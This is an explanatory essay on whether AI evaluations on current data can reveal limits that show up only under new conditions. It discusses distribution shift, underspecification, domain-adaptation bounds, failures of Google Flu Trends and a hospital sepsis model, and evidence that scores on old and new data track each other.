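# Do AI evaluations built on current data miss limits that appear only in new conditions?

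## What a test on current data can establish

An AI evaluation measures how well a system does a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or forecasting tomorrow's temperature. Evaluators mostly use examples that resemble current data, because those are the examples they have. But a system may have a limit that has no effect under present conditions and a large effect once they change. Researchers disagree about how often ordinary tests miss such limits, and about whether old records, withheld data or simulations would expose them earlier.

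### The held-out test

In the standard test, developers train a model on one part of their examples and test it on the rest, the held-out test set, so that memorising the training examples does not raise its score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the spread of this practice to DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department. AI researchers had promised the agency more than they delivered, and in the late 1980s it turned to concrete problems with public training data and judged the results on data not used in training. In MNIST, a well-known benchmark of this type, models identify handwritten digits, and current methods get about 99.87% right.

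A score like that is an average over the held-out examples. If f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the correct outcome and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, then over n examples

empirical error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

A developer wants to know the expected error, which is the average penalty over all the new examples that the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the empirical error is a sound estimate of it. The test data must be independent of the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be independent draws from the same distribution.

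A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs and how often each outcome occurs given that input. New examples that follow the training data's distribution are in-distribution, and those that don't are out-of-distribution. Developers take held-out test examples from the same collection as the training examples, so a held-out test meets the requirement of a single distribution almost automatically, which makes the requirement easy to forget.

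Even within one distribution, a score can estimate two different quantities. *New Report*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions of a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The uncertainty is larger for the wider population, so two language models can differ significantly in accuracy on the questions of GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is still limited to similar questions. The tested range is the set of conditions that the evaluation data cover. A prediction for conditions outside that range is an extrapolation, and a held-out test includes no such predictions.

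### How conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution on which developers trained or tested a system and the one it meets in use. Statisticians write the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y in two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y),

where P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students have learned, uses this identity to sort shifts by the factor that changes.

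In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but the training data contained no cartoons.

In a label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but each outcome still goes with the same inputs. Disease is the usual example, because a disease causes the same symptoms when it becomes more common. Suppose that 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a certain cough. A person with the cough has about an 8% chance of being sick when 1% of the population is sick, and about a 69% chance when 20% is. A model that learned the lower figure will underestimate the risk after the disease spreads, and sick people will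 be sent home as a result.

Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. When psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, a patient with the same complaints gets a different label. Dive into Deep Learning also gives an extreme example, in which the label for every "cat" changes to "dog" overnight but the animals look exactly the same. Nobody could detect that change from the inputs alone. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any method that learns from examples, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in this relation.

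Actual changes tend to affect both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, mention models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, and that fail when the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Hotter days change the inputs, while rooftop solar panels change the relation between temperature and demand, because a household that has them buys less power on an equally hot day.

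### A limit that does not bind

A small invented case shows how a perfect score can go with a large error. A waterworks can deliver 100 units a day. It supplies whatever its customers demand up to that figure and no more, so

delivery = min(demand, 100).

On every day in the records, demand was between 40 and 80. A model trained on these records learns the rule "delivery equals demand" and predicts every held-out day exactly. Testing it on a thousand more such days would still give a perfect score, because the waterworks can deliver up to 100 and so meets demand in full on each of them. Then a heatwave raises demand to 130. The model predicts a delivery of 130, but the waterworks delivers only 100.

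A limit is binding when it changes the outcome in the conditions at hand. The capacity of the waterworks binds only when demand exceeds 100, and below that it leaves no trace in the data. A plant with a capacity of 85, a plant with a capacity of 100 and a plant with no limit at all would have produced the same records, down to the last digit. So the trouble does not lie in careless testing or a poor choice of metric: no analysis of those records alone could tell the three plants apart. (Machine-learning researchers call the general condition, in which many models fit the data equally well but behave differently elsewhere, underspecification.)

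A single old record could reveal a limit that recent records don't, however many there are. If the archive includes a day when demand was 115 and the waterworks delivered only 100, the model's prediction of 115 will be too high by 15.

The old record is a valid test only if the plant's capacity was the same then. Suppose the plant once had an extra pump and could deliver 120. The record would then show 115 units demanded and 115 delivered, which would seem to confirm the wrong model. If the old capacity was 90, the record would show that there is a limit but put it in the wrong place. Whoever uses the record therefore needs a separate argument that the relation between demand and delivery has not changed since, and every test design that draws on old data needs the same kind of argument.

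### Rare conditions and absent ones

The waterworks records contain no day with demand above 100. If they contained a few such days, the case would be different. Much confusion about testing comes from treating "few" and "none" as if they differed only in degree.

Rare conditions are a problem of quantity. If demand exceeds 100 on one day in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 days has about a 95% chance of including at least one such day. Statisticians can also make the rare cases count for more. When only the inputs have shifted, they multiply each old example by the weight

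β(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where q(x) is the probability of that input in the old data and p(x) its probability in the new conditions. If high-demand days made up 1% of the records and will make up 20% of next year, each of them counts 20 times and every other day about 0.8 times. The reweighted average then estimates next year's error from last year's data, although it leans heavily on a handful of days.

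According to Dive into Deep Learning, the calculation works only if every case that can occur in the new conditions had a nonzero probability in the old ones. Otherwise, q(x) is zero for some case where p(x) is not, so the weight is infinite and there is no old example to apply it to. The same chapter describes a face detector that did well on all benchmarks. Its training set had no close-ups in which the face filled the whole image, and the detector failed on them.

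Chen and Xia (2026) formalize this distinction in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region of inputs to which it gives any probability. They prove that when new inputs fall outside the support of the old ones, the old data do not determine the relation between input and outcome there. An average of that relation over the new inputs can then take arbitrary values, so earlier measures of concept shift, which rely on such averages, cannot be estimated. Their own measure avoids this problem by pairing new inputs mainly with nearby old ones and comparing the outcomes. For the waterworks, that might mean comparing a day when demand was 130 with a day when it was 80. The measure requires outcomes for both old and new inputs, so somebody must already have recorded what happened at 130.

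Where records are missing, an assumption about smoothness can still bound the model's error. Suppose an engineer is sure that delivery never changes by more than one unit when demand changes by one, and the model is exactly right at a demand of 80. Between 80 and 130, the model's prediction rises by 50, while true delivery could do anything from falling by 50 to rising by 50, so the error at 130 is between 0 and 100. The actual error of 30 is within that range, but the range is too wide for planning a water supply. Its width comes entirely from the engineer's assumption, since the test established only that the model was right at 80.

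### What zero failures establish

Suppose that a system passes all of its tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: zero failures in n independent tests put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand passes put it below 0.03%.

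*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. A drug can still carry a risk of such side effects. AI evaluations sometimes use far smaller samples than drug trials. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false signals in a check of 20 components, which by the exact formula still allows a rate of up to 13.9%. The paper adds that the figure is no guarantee for classes of component outside the sample.

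Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If the model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts, 299 prompts would be enough to keep the chance of seeing none below 5%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is large enough for that, but it gives little information about rarer harms. A clean result on all 520 prompts lowers the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only 23%. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, lists the match between test inputs and deployment inputs as a separate requirement from sample size. Adding more prompts of the same kind does not improve that match.

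Suppose the waterworks model has passed on 10,000 days and, for simplicity, that the days are independent. Its failure rate is then below 0.03% for days drawn from the same distribution as those 10,000. Analysts can also apply the rule to a subgroup, with n as the size of the subgroup. If 30 of the days had demand above 78, the bound for such days is about 10%. No days had demand above 100, so the rule gives no bound for them. If 5% of next year's days go above 100, the model will fail on 5% of days, more than 160 times the certified rate, even though the certificate was correct when it was issued.

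More refined statistics also require that conditions in use match those in testing or differ in known ways. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session with an AI agent brings a new kind of failure. It builds on a 1953 method originally meant for estimating how likely the next animal in a survey is to belong to a new species. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions, so 12 such kinds in 1,000 sessions suggest a chance of about 1.2%. The paper turns this into an upper bound that remains valid even if testers check it after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough. It also proves that the chance of a new kind of failure shrinks towards zero as testing continues, provided that the inputs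 keep coming from one fixed distribution. An extension covers tests whose mix of tasks differs from the mix in use, but testers must know how the two differ, so it does not cover conditions that nobody has foreseen.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for real AI systems. Some hold that current tests miss limits that take effect only in new conditions, and that a high score is no evidence that a system lacks such limits. Others hold that current scores predict performance elsewhere well enough to be useful, because systems that do better on current data also tend to do better on other kinds of data. A third view is that the answer depends on whether testers can sample the new conditions or use knowledge of the system to work out what would happen in them.

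## The view that present-day tests miss such limits

The case for this view does not depend on careless testers or weak systems. It starts from what makes a test result count as evidence. A good score counts against a hidden limit only if the score would have been less likely with the limit than without it, and the weight of that evidence is the ratio

P(score | no limit) / P(score | limit).

In the waterworks example, a model that has learned the plant's capacity and one that has not would both predict every recorded day exactly. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so a perfect score does not change the odds that a model has learned the capacity.

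That answers the question for an invented plant. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained AI systems behave the same way, and researchers have run some good ones.

### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined how underspecification arises in practice. Nothing in an underspecified training process favors a model that will also do well in new conditions, even if the process could return one.

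Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infectious disease, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β × (S/N) × I − I/D,

where β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, D is the number of days they stay infectious, N is the population and S is the number of people who can still catch it. Early in an epidemic almost everybody can still catch it, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts reveal that difference and nothing else about β or D.

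A disease with β = 0.8 and D = 2 and another with β = 0.35 and D = 20 both grow at a rate of 0.3 a day, so their early records look the same. But in the standard solution of the model, the first peaks with about 8% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 58%. The limit here is the supply of people left to infect, which has almost no effect until a good part of the population has had the disease. Epidemiologists get around this problem by estimating D separately from outside knowledge, such as measurements of how the virus develops in patients.

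D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photographs of the ImageNet benchmark. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the network's starting values. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. With these spreads, the best of 50 copies would typically score about ten points higher than the worst on the pixelated photographs, but only about half a point higher on the ordinary ones. The ordinary scores also didn't help identify the better copies, because their correlation with the scores on damaged images was weak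 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

All 50 copies lost more than half of their accuracy on pixelated images. The average drop was 56 points and the spread between copies was only 2.4, so the random seed does not explain most of the loss. But the copies did differ, which means that the training data and the held-out score together did not determine how a copy would handle pixelation, and that it also depended on something arbitrary.

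The second case is a model that uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients to train and test 15 versions of it, with five random seeds for each of three similar network designs. On held-out records, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that combines the share of true cases caught with the share of warnings that were correct.

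Hospital records reflect how a hospital works as well as how sick its patients are. Most patients have a broad set of blood tests in the morning, while doctors order extra tests at other hours for patients they are worried about. A model can therefore learn something about a patient's risk from the time of a test. To test how much the versions relied on this, the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The versions performed worse, and their scores differed more from one another. Two networks that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the warnings that the changes added or removed came at different points in patients' records for the two networks.

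In a preliminary check, a version of the model trained without time stamps did just as well on the held-out records. A hospital could have used that version instead, but the standard test results gave nobody a reason to choose it. If the hospital later moved its blood tests to the afternoon, it would start to matter whether its model had been trained with time stamps.

Language models of the time behaved the same way. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and then trained 20 versions of each copy to judge whether two sentences mean similar things. The resulting 100 models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They differed far more in how closely they tied professions to gender. The correlation between their gender associations and US employment figures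 ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

These results date from 2020 and come from models that are tiny by current standards. They're hard to repeat at today's scale because training a leading language model 50 times would cost too much. The test was also mild, according to the paper. Changing the seed covers only a small part of the set of models that fit the data equally well. Developers make many other arbitrary choices, which could produce larger differences.

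### What a bound on the new error contains

Learning theory has a result that separates what a test on old data measures from what it leaves out. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier that developers train under one distribution (the old conditions) and use under another (the new ones). In its basic form, their bound is

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ.

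A held-out test estimates the old error. The other two terms depend on the class of rules from which the developers choose their classifier.

The divergence d measures how much the inputs have changed, relative to this class of rules. Each pair of rules in the class disagrees at some rate on old inputs and at some rate on new inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 2.

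The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors under the old and new conditions that any single rule in the class can reach. If λ is large, no rule in the class does well under both, and training on old data cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the new conditions.

The proof is short. Let h be the trained classifier and h* the rule with the lowest total error.

1. Under the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on new inputs.
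2. By the definition of d, that rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher than the rate on old inputs.
3. On old inputs, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*.

Adding these up gives the old error of h, plus ½d, plus the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

The three terms require different data:

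| Term | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Old error | Old inputs with their outcomes |
| ½d | Old inputs and new inputs, without outcomes |
| λ | Inputs and outcomes from both conditions |

To estimate d, Ben-David and colleagues propose training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The value of d ranges from 0, when no classifier of the right type can do better than guessing, to 2, when one can separate them perfectly. This method doesn't require outcomes, but it does require a sample of new inputs, which isn't available before conditions change. Estimating λ is harder still, because it requires recorded outcomes from the new conditions.

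The waterworks example shows how little the old error has to do with the rest. Suppose the model only has to predict whether the plant will meet the day's demand in full, and every available rule gives "yes" up to some level of demand and "no" above it. The rule "always yes" is right on every recorded day, so its old error is zero.

Next year, demand goes above 100 on 5% of days and otherwise looks as it did before. The rules "yes up to 80" and "always yes" agree on all the old days but disagree on 5% of the new ones, so ½d is 0.05. The rule "yes up to 100" is right in both years, so λ is 0. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 5%, and "always yes" is wrong on 5% of next year's days.

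Suppose instead that demand stays evenly spread between 40 and 80, but a broken pump cuts the plant's capacity to 60. The inputs are the same as before, so d is 0. The plant now falls short on half of all days. No single cut-off suits both years, and the lowest total error is 50%, so λ is 0.5. "Always yes" is wrong half the time, which is again the most the bound allows. The old error was zero in both cases, and would also have been zero if nothing had changed.

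The full theorem has another term for the uncertainty in estimating d from a limited sample. Even for rules as simple as these, with 10,000 inputs from each period and 95% confidence, this term adds about 0.19. For a neural network with millions of parameters, it is usually so large that the bound allows any error rate. The inequality is much more useful for showing which quantities have to be small than for calculating an error rate.

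In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that, without outcomes from the new conditions, no algorithm can in general make up for missing information of this kind. Their result holds even if the learner has unlimited unlabelled new inputs and can assume covariate shift, in which only the inputs change. Adding the assumption that d is small still does not guarantee success, nor does adding the assumption that λ is small.

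Their counterexample for a small d amounts to a street with odd house numbers on one side and even numbers on the other. The records cover only the odd side, where no house floods. The new customers live on the even side, where every house floods. Any stretch of the street has nearly the same share of the odd houses as of the even ones, so a rule based on a cut-off in house number can hardly separate the two groups, and d is close to zero. The relation between house number and flooding has not changed either, because no house is in both groups. But a model trained on the records predicts that no house floods, which is wrong for nearly every new house.

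The same paper shows that reweighting old examples to match the new inputs can help a great deal on one problem and do great harm on another, even when the two problems look identical in the training data.

These theorems put an upper bound on the error in the worst case, and a model may do much better than its bound. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, observe that only some shifts make a deployed model worse. They add that it can be hard to find out which kind has occurred, because in medicine outcomes are expensive to collect and sometimes lie in the future. One of their tasks is to predict whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so it can take two weeks to learn that a prediction was wrong.

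### Good orbits, wrong forces

The kidney model and the image classifiers are old, and newer kinds of model might pick up more of the structure behind their data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the orbits of planets. Kepler could describe orbits very accurately, but people needed Newton's law of gravitation to explain them and to solve problems that had nothing to do with orbits. The study tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

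Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens, the units of input, which here were mostly coordinates. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of that of a baseline that predicted no movement.

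By the usual standard this is a superb model. The team then trained it a little further on a different quantity, the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had organised its knowledge of orbits around this law should need only a few examples to get the forces right. The researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and the predictions for the other points were poor.

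They repeated the exercise with about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program returned five different formulas for five samples of the network's predictions. None of them was Newton's, and three didn't contain the distance at all. For comparison, the team gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that copies from the two most similar known cases. The same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

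The comparison slightly favors the simple method, which was given the planets' masses. The orbits in the network's training data contained practically no information about those masses. The force on a planet and its resistance to being moved are both proportional to its mass, so the two effects cancel, and a heavy planet follows the same path as a light one around a much heavier sun. Mass therefore had no effect in the conditions on which the developers trained and tested the network, like the waterworks' capacity on a quiet day.

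Vafa and colleagues took two steps that partly answer this objection. They added the true force at two points of every test orbit to the training examples, which left only the effect of distance to account for within each orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each mass does affect the motion. The formula recovered from that network was also wrong, with the force falling exponentially with distance.

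A second experiment, on the board game Othello, gives a clearer idea of what such networks learn in place of the underlying rules. The team trained several types of network on transcripts of 20 million games, and more than 99% of the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal. The researchers then trained the networks further to reconstruct the position on the board. The reconstructions often had errors, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was the task their developers scored, but their knowledge of the rest of the position was unreliable.

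The force experiment changes the task rather than the inputs, so it doesn't show that the network would mispredict an orbit under any particular new conditions. Some of the Othello results also support the other side. The team gave the networks three new tasks, such as saying which player had more pieces on the board. All five types of network did better on all three tasks if they had first learned to predict moves, even though they had not learned the full state of the board. The transformer's accuracy on the piece-counting task went from 75% to 96%. But the experiments do show that a network can predict unseen cases from the same source almost perfectly and still have the wrong law, or no single law at all.

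In the same paper, the researchers also tested three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law certainly appeared many times in all three models' training data. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, five solar systems is a small sample, and the companies have since released stronger models. Still, the test illustrates that a model can have a law in its training data and fail to apply it when the question doesn't name it.

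### Two systems in use

Laboratory results don't show whether anything similar happens to systems that people rely on. Google Flu Trends is the best-known case. It used the frequency of certain web searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a week or two before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its figures. Its developers searched through 50 million common search terms and kept the 45 that together tracked the CDC's figures best. On later weeks held back for testing, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine US regions, as the developers reported in *Nature* in 2009.

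In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, began to spread outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends largely missed the first wave. David Lazer and colleagues argued in *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014, that the system had partly been detecting winter. Flu and winter had come together in all of its training and test data, so terms people searched because it was winter predicted flu as well as terms they searched because they were ill. Testing on held-out weeks didn't expose the problem because those weeks came from the same kind of season. The developers knew about the danger and had removed some obvious seasonal terms, such as searches about high-school basketball, but the data gave them no way to recognise the less obvious ones.

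Google revised the system after the pandemic, and it then began to overestimate flu instead. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Reusing CDC figures that were three weeks old would have given better results. The likely causes were news coverage, which prompted healthy people to search for flu, and Google's own changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related terms, which altered what people typed. Both changed the relation between searching and being ill. In terms of the bound, the 2009 failure came mostly from new inputs and the later one from λ.

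The second case is a model that many hospitals in the United States use to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was built by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. Andrew Wong and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021, compared its alerts in 24 hospitals before and after the first COVID-19 cases arrived in early 2020. The hospitals had cancelled operations and held 35% fewer patients, but total alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020.

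This case is weaker than it first looks because Wong and colleagues counted alerts without measuring how many were wrong. The patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis, so some of the extra alerts were probably justified. The figures do show how fast the model's behaviour changed when the patient population changed. A nurse who had learned what an alert meant in January had to learn it again in April, and the hospital could not have predicted the size of that change from any test on 2019 patients.

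### Were these systems just badly built?

An obvious objection is that these examples involve small, old or clumsy systems, and there is a good deal of truth in it. Google Flu Trends fitted millions of candidate terms to 1,152 data points, which made chance matches likely. The sepsis model was already performing poorly before the pandemic. In a separate evaluation on patients from 2018 and 2019, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The orbit model, with 109 million parameters, is far smaller than a commercial language model.

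Size does help in some of the experiments. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image tests with a larger classifier that its developers had first trained on some 300 million images. It got 55.5% of the pixelated photographs right, against 19.7% for ResNet-50. But the copies still differed from one another. The standard deviation of their scores was 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast, compared with 0.09 on the ordinary test, so the ordinary score still didn't show which copy to use.

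Better network design can help too. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravitation from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from the orbit model's failure and looks for the cause in the network's inductive biases, the tendencies that determine which of many possible patterns a network learns from the same data. If those biases are the cause, the failure comes from one way of building transformers, and engineers may be able to fix it.

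But the reply is about systems, so it doesn't answer a view about tests. Even if the orbit model was badly built, its held-out score of above 0.9999 did not reveal that. The researchers found the fault by posing a different problem to which they already knew the answer. Google Flu Trends also passed its held-out test, with a correlation of 0.97, despite faults that are easy to list in hindsight.

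Scaling up overcomes the objection only if it adds data from the missing conditions. A century of text includes accounts of spring pandemics, so a language model trained on it need not be hurt by the lack of off-season flu in five years of search data. If a limit has no effect anywhere in the existing data, more data of the same kind won't help, however large the network is.

The view goes too far in treating every limit as one of that kind. Many limits have a faint effect under present conditions that a large enough test will detect. Others tend to occur in systems that are worse overall. In those cases a good score does make a hidden limit less likely, because scores on different kinds of data often rise and fall together. The ratio at the start of this section is exactly 1 only if the limit has no effect on the score and no connection with anything else that does. This condition holds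 by construction for the capacity of the waterworks. For pixelated photographs, it was close to true among copies of one network but plainly false between ResNet-50 and its larger successor.

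## The view that present-day scores predict performance elsewhere

If models' scores on different kinds of data rise and fall together, an ordinary test gives developers useful information about conditions they haven't tested. Researchers have compared the scores of thousands of image classifiers on an old test and a new one, and the two scores usually track each other far more closely than Ben-David and colleagues' bound requires.

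### A second ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost a decade. Some of the progress might not have been real, because developers tend to keep settings that happen to suit the test photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test set in the same way as the old one. They took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, at around the same time as the old ones, and had crowd workers label them under the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes.

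Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The overall loss equaled about five years of progress in the field, and chance in the choice of photographs could explain only about one point of it.

But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both ImageNet tests. A simple formula in percentage points describes the relation:

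new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old test, the formula gives 66.7%, and the true figure was 67.0%.

The slope of 1.11 also counts against the suspicion about tuning, because it means that more accurate models tended to lose less accuracy on the new photographs. If tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, since they had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates from their collection, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

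### Accuracy on the line

The new photographs came from the same source as the old ones, so this was a very mild shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tried many other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on old and new data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

A straight line cannot fit raw accuracies over the whole range, because no model can go above 100%. The researchers therefore applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the last few points before 100% count for as much as a long climb in the middle. The fitted line is

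Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

with a different slope a and intercept b for each shift. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, a is about 0.83 and b about −0.23. A model that gets 90% of clear images right should then get about 80% of foggy ones, and a model at 95% should get about 87%.

The table gives some of Miller and colleagues' results. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

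| Old data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 images | The same images with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
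| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite result is the most relevant because the new images came from later years. A developer in 2013 could not have tested on them, but ranking models on the older images would have given almost the right order for the newer ones.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers also trained models on anything from 1% to 80% of the training images, tested them after every pass through the data and varied their size and settings. The models' scores moved up and down the line but stayed on it, as did those of much older methods, such as copying the label of the most similar known image. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found something similar in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Across seven collections of datasets, ordinary training did as well as the best methods designed for unfamiliar data.

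Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of why a line appears. Suppose that the two classes are clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and that a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and it also moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the one direction that matters to a given classifier, so this movement has hardly any effect. What remains is

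Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, every classifier at 95% falls to about 87.5%, and every classifier at 90% to about 81.5%.

The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the models learned. That is plausible for fog or a new camera, but false when the change affects what the models rely on, as when news coverage changed why people searched for flu. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can become highly irregular if someone who knows the models chooses the direction.

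### Estimating the line without outcomes

Using the line requires its slope and intercept, and fitting them normally takes labelled data from the new conditions. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to do this without labels for neural networks. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one.

The researchers measure how often many pairs of networks agree on old inputs and on new, unlabelled ones, and fit a line to the transformed agreement rates. They then apply that line to each network's accuracy on the old inputs to estimate its accuracy on the new ones.

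This method works because the accuracy and agreement lines are nearly the same whenever accuracy follows a line. For the satellite images, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163, and the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a network with 60% accuracy on old images, the accuracy line gives about 53% on new ones and the agreement line gives about 55%. Across the datasets with a clear line, the estimates were off by an average of two points or less. Where accuracy followed no line, agreement usually didn't either, so developers have some warning that the estimate is unreliable.

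Nobody has fully explained why agreement between networks predicts their accuracy, and the method should fail badly when networks have learned the same shortcut, because they will agree even when the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when the data had no misleading cues but was too high when it did. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy without labels, found that current methods fail when a strong misleading cue defines the subgroups. The agreement method ranked models well, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92, when the subgroups came from splitting one image collection by type of object, with no such cue.

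The method also can't detect changes that leave the models' inputs the same. After the waterworks' pump breaks, for example, the models receive the same inputs as before, give the same answers and agree as often, so the estimate would show no loss of accuracy. When the inputs do change, someone has to collect the new ones before the method can be used. It can save a hospital the cost of labelling its new scans, but it can't estimate accuracy before those scans are taken.

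### The argument from data coverage

Another argument for the view is that few conditions will be new to a model trained on a large part of the internet. That training data will include fog, night scenes and cartoons. Conditions that are absent from a small dataset are only rare in a large one, and a large enough test can measure performance on them.

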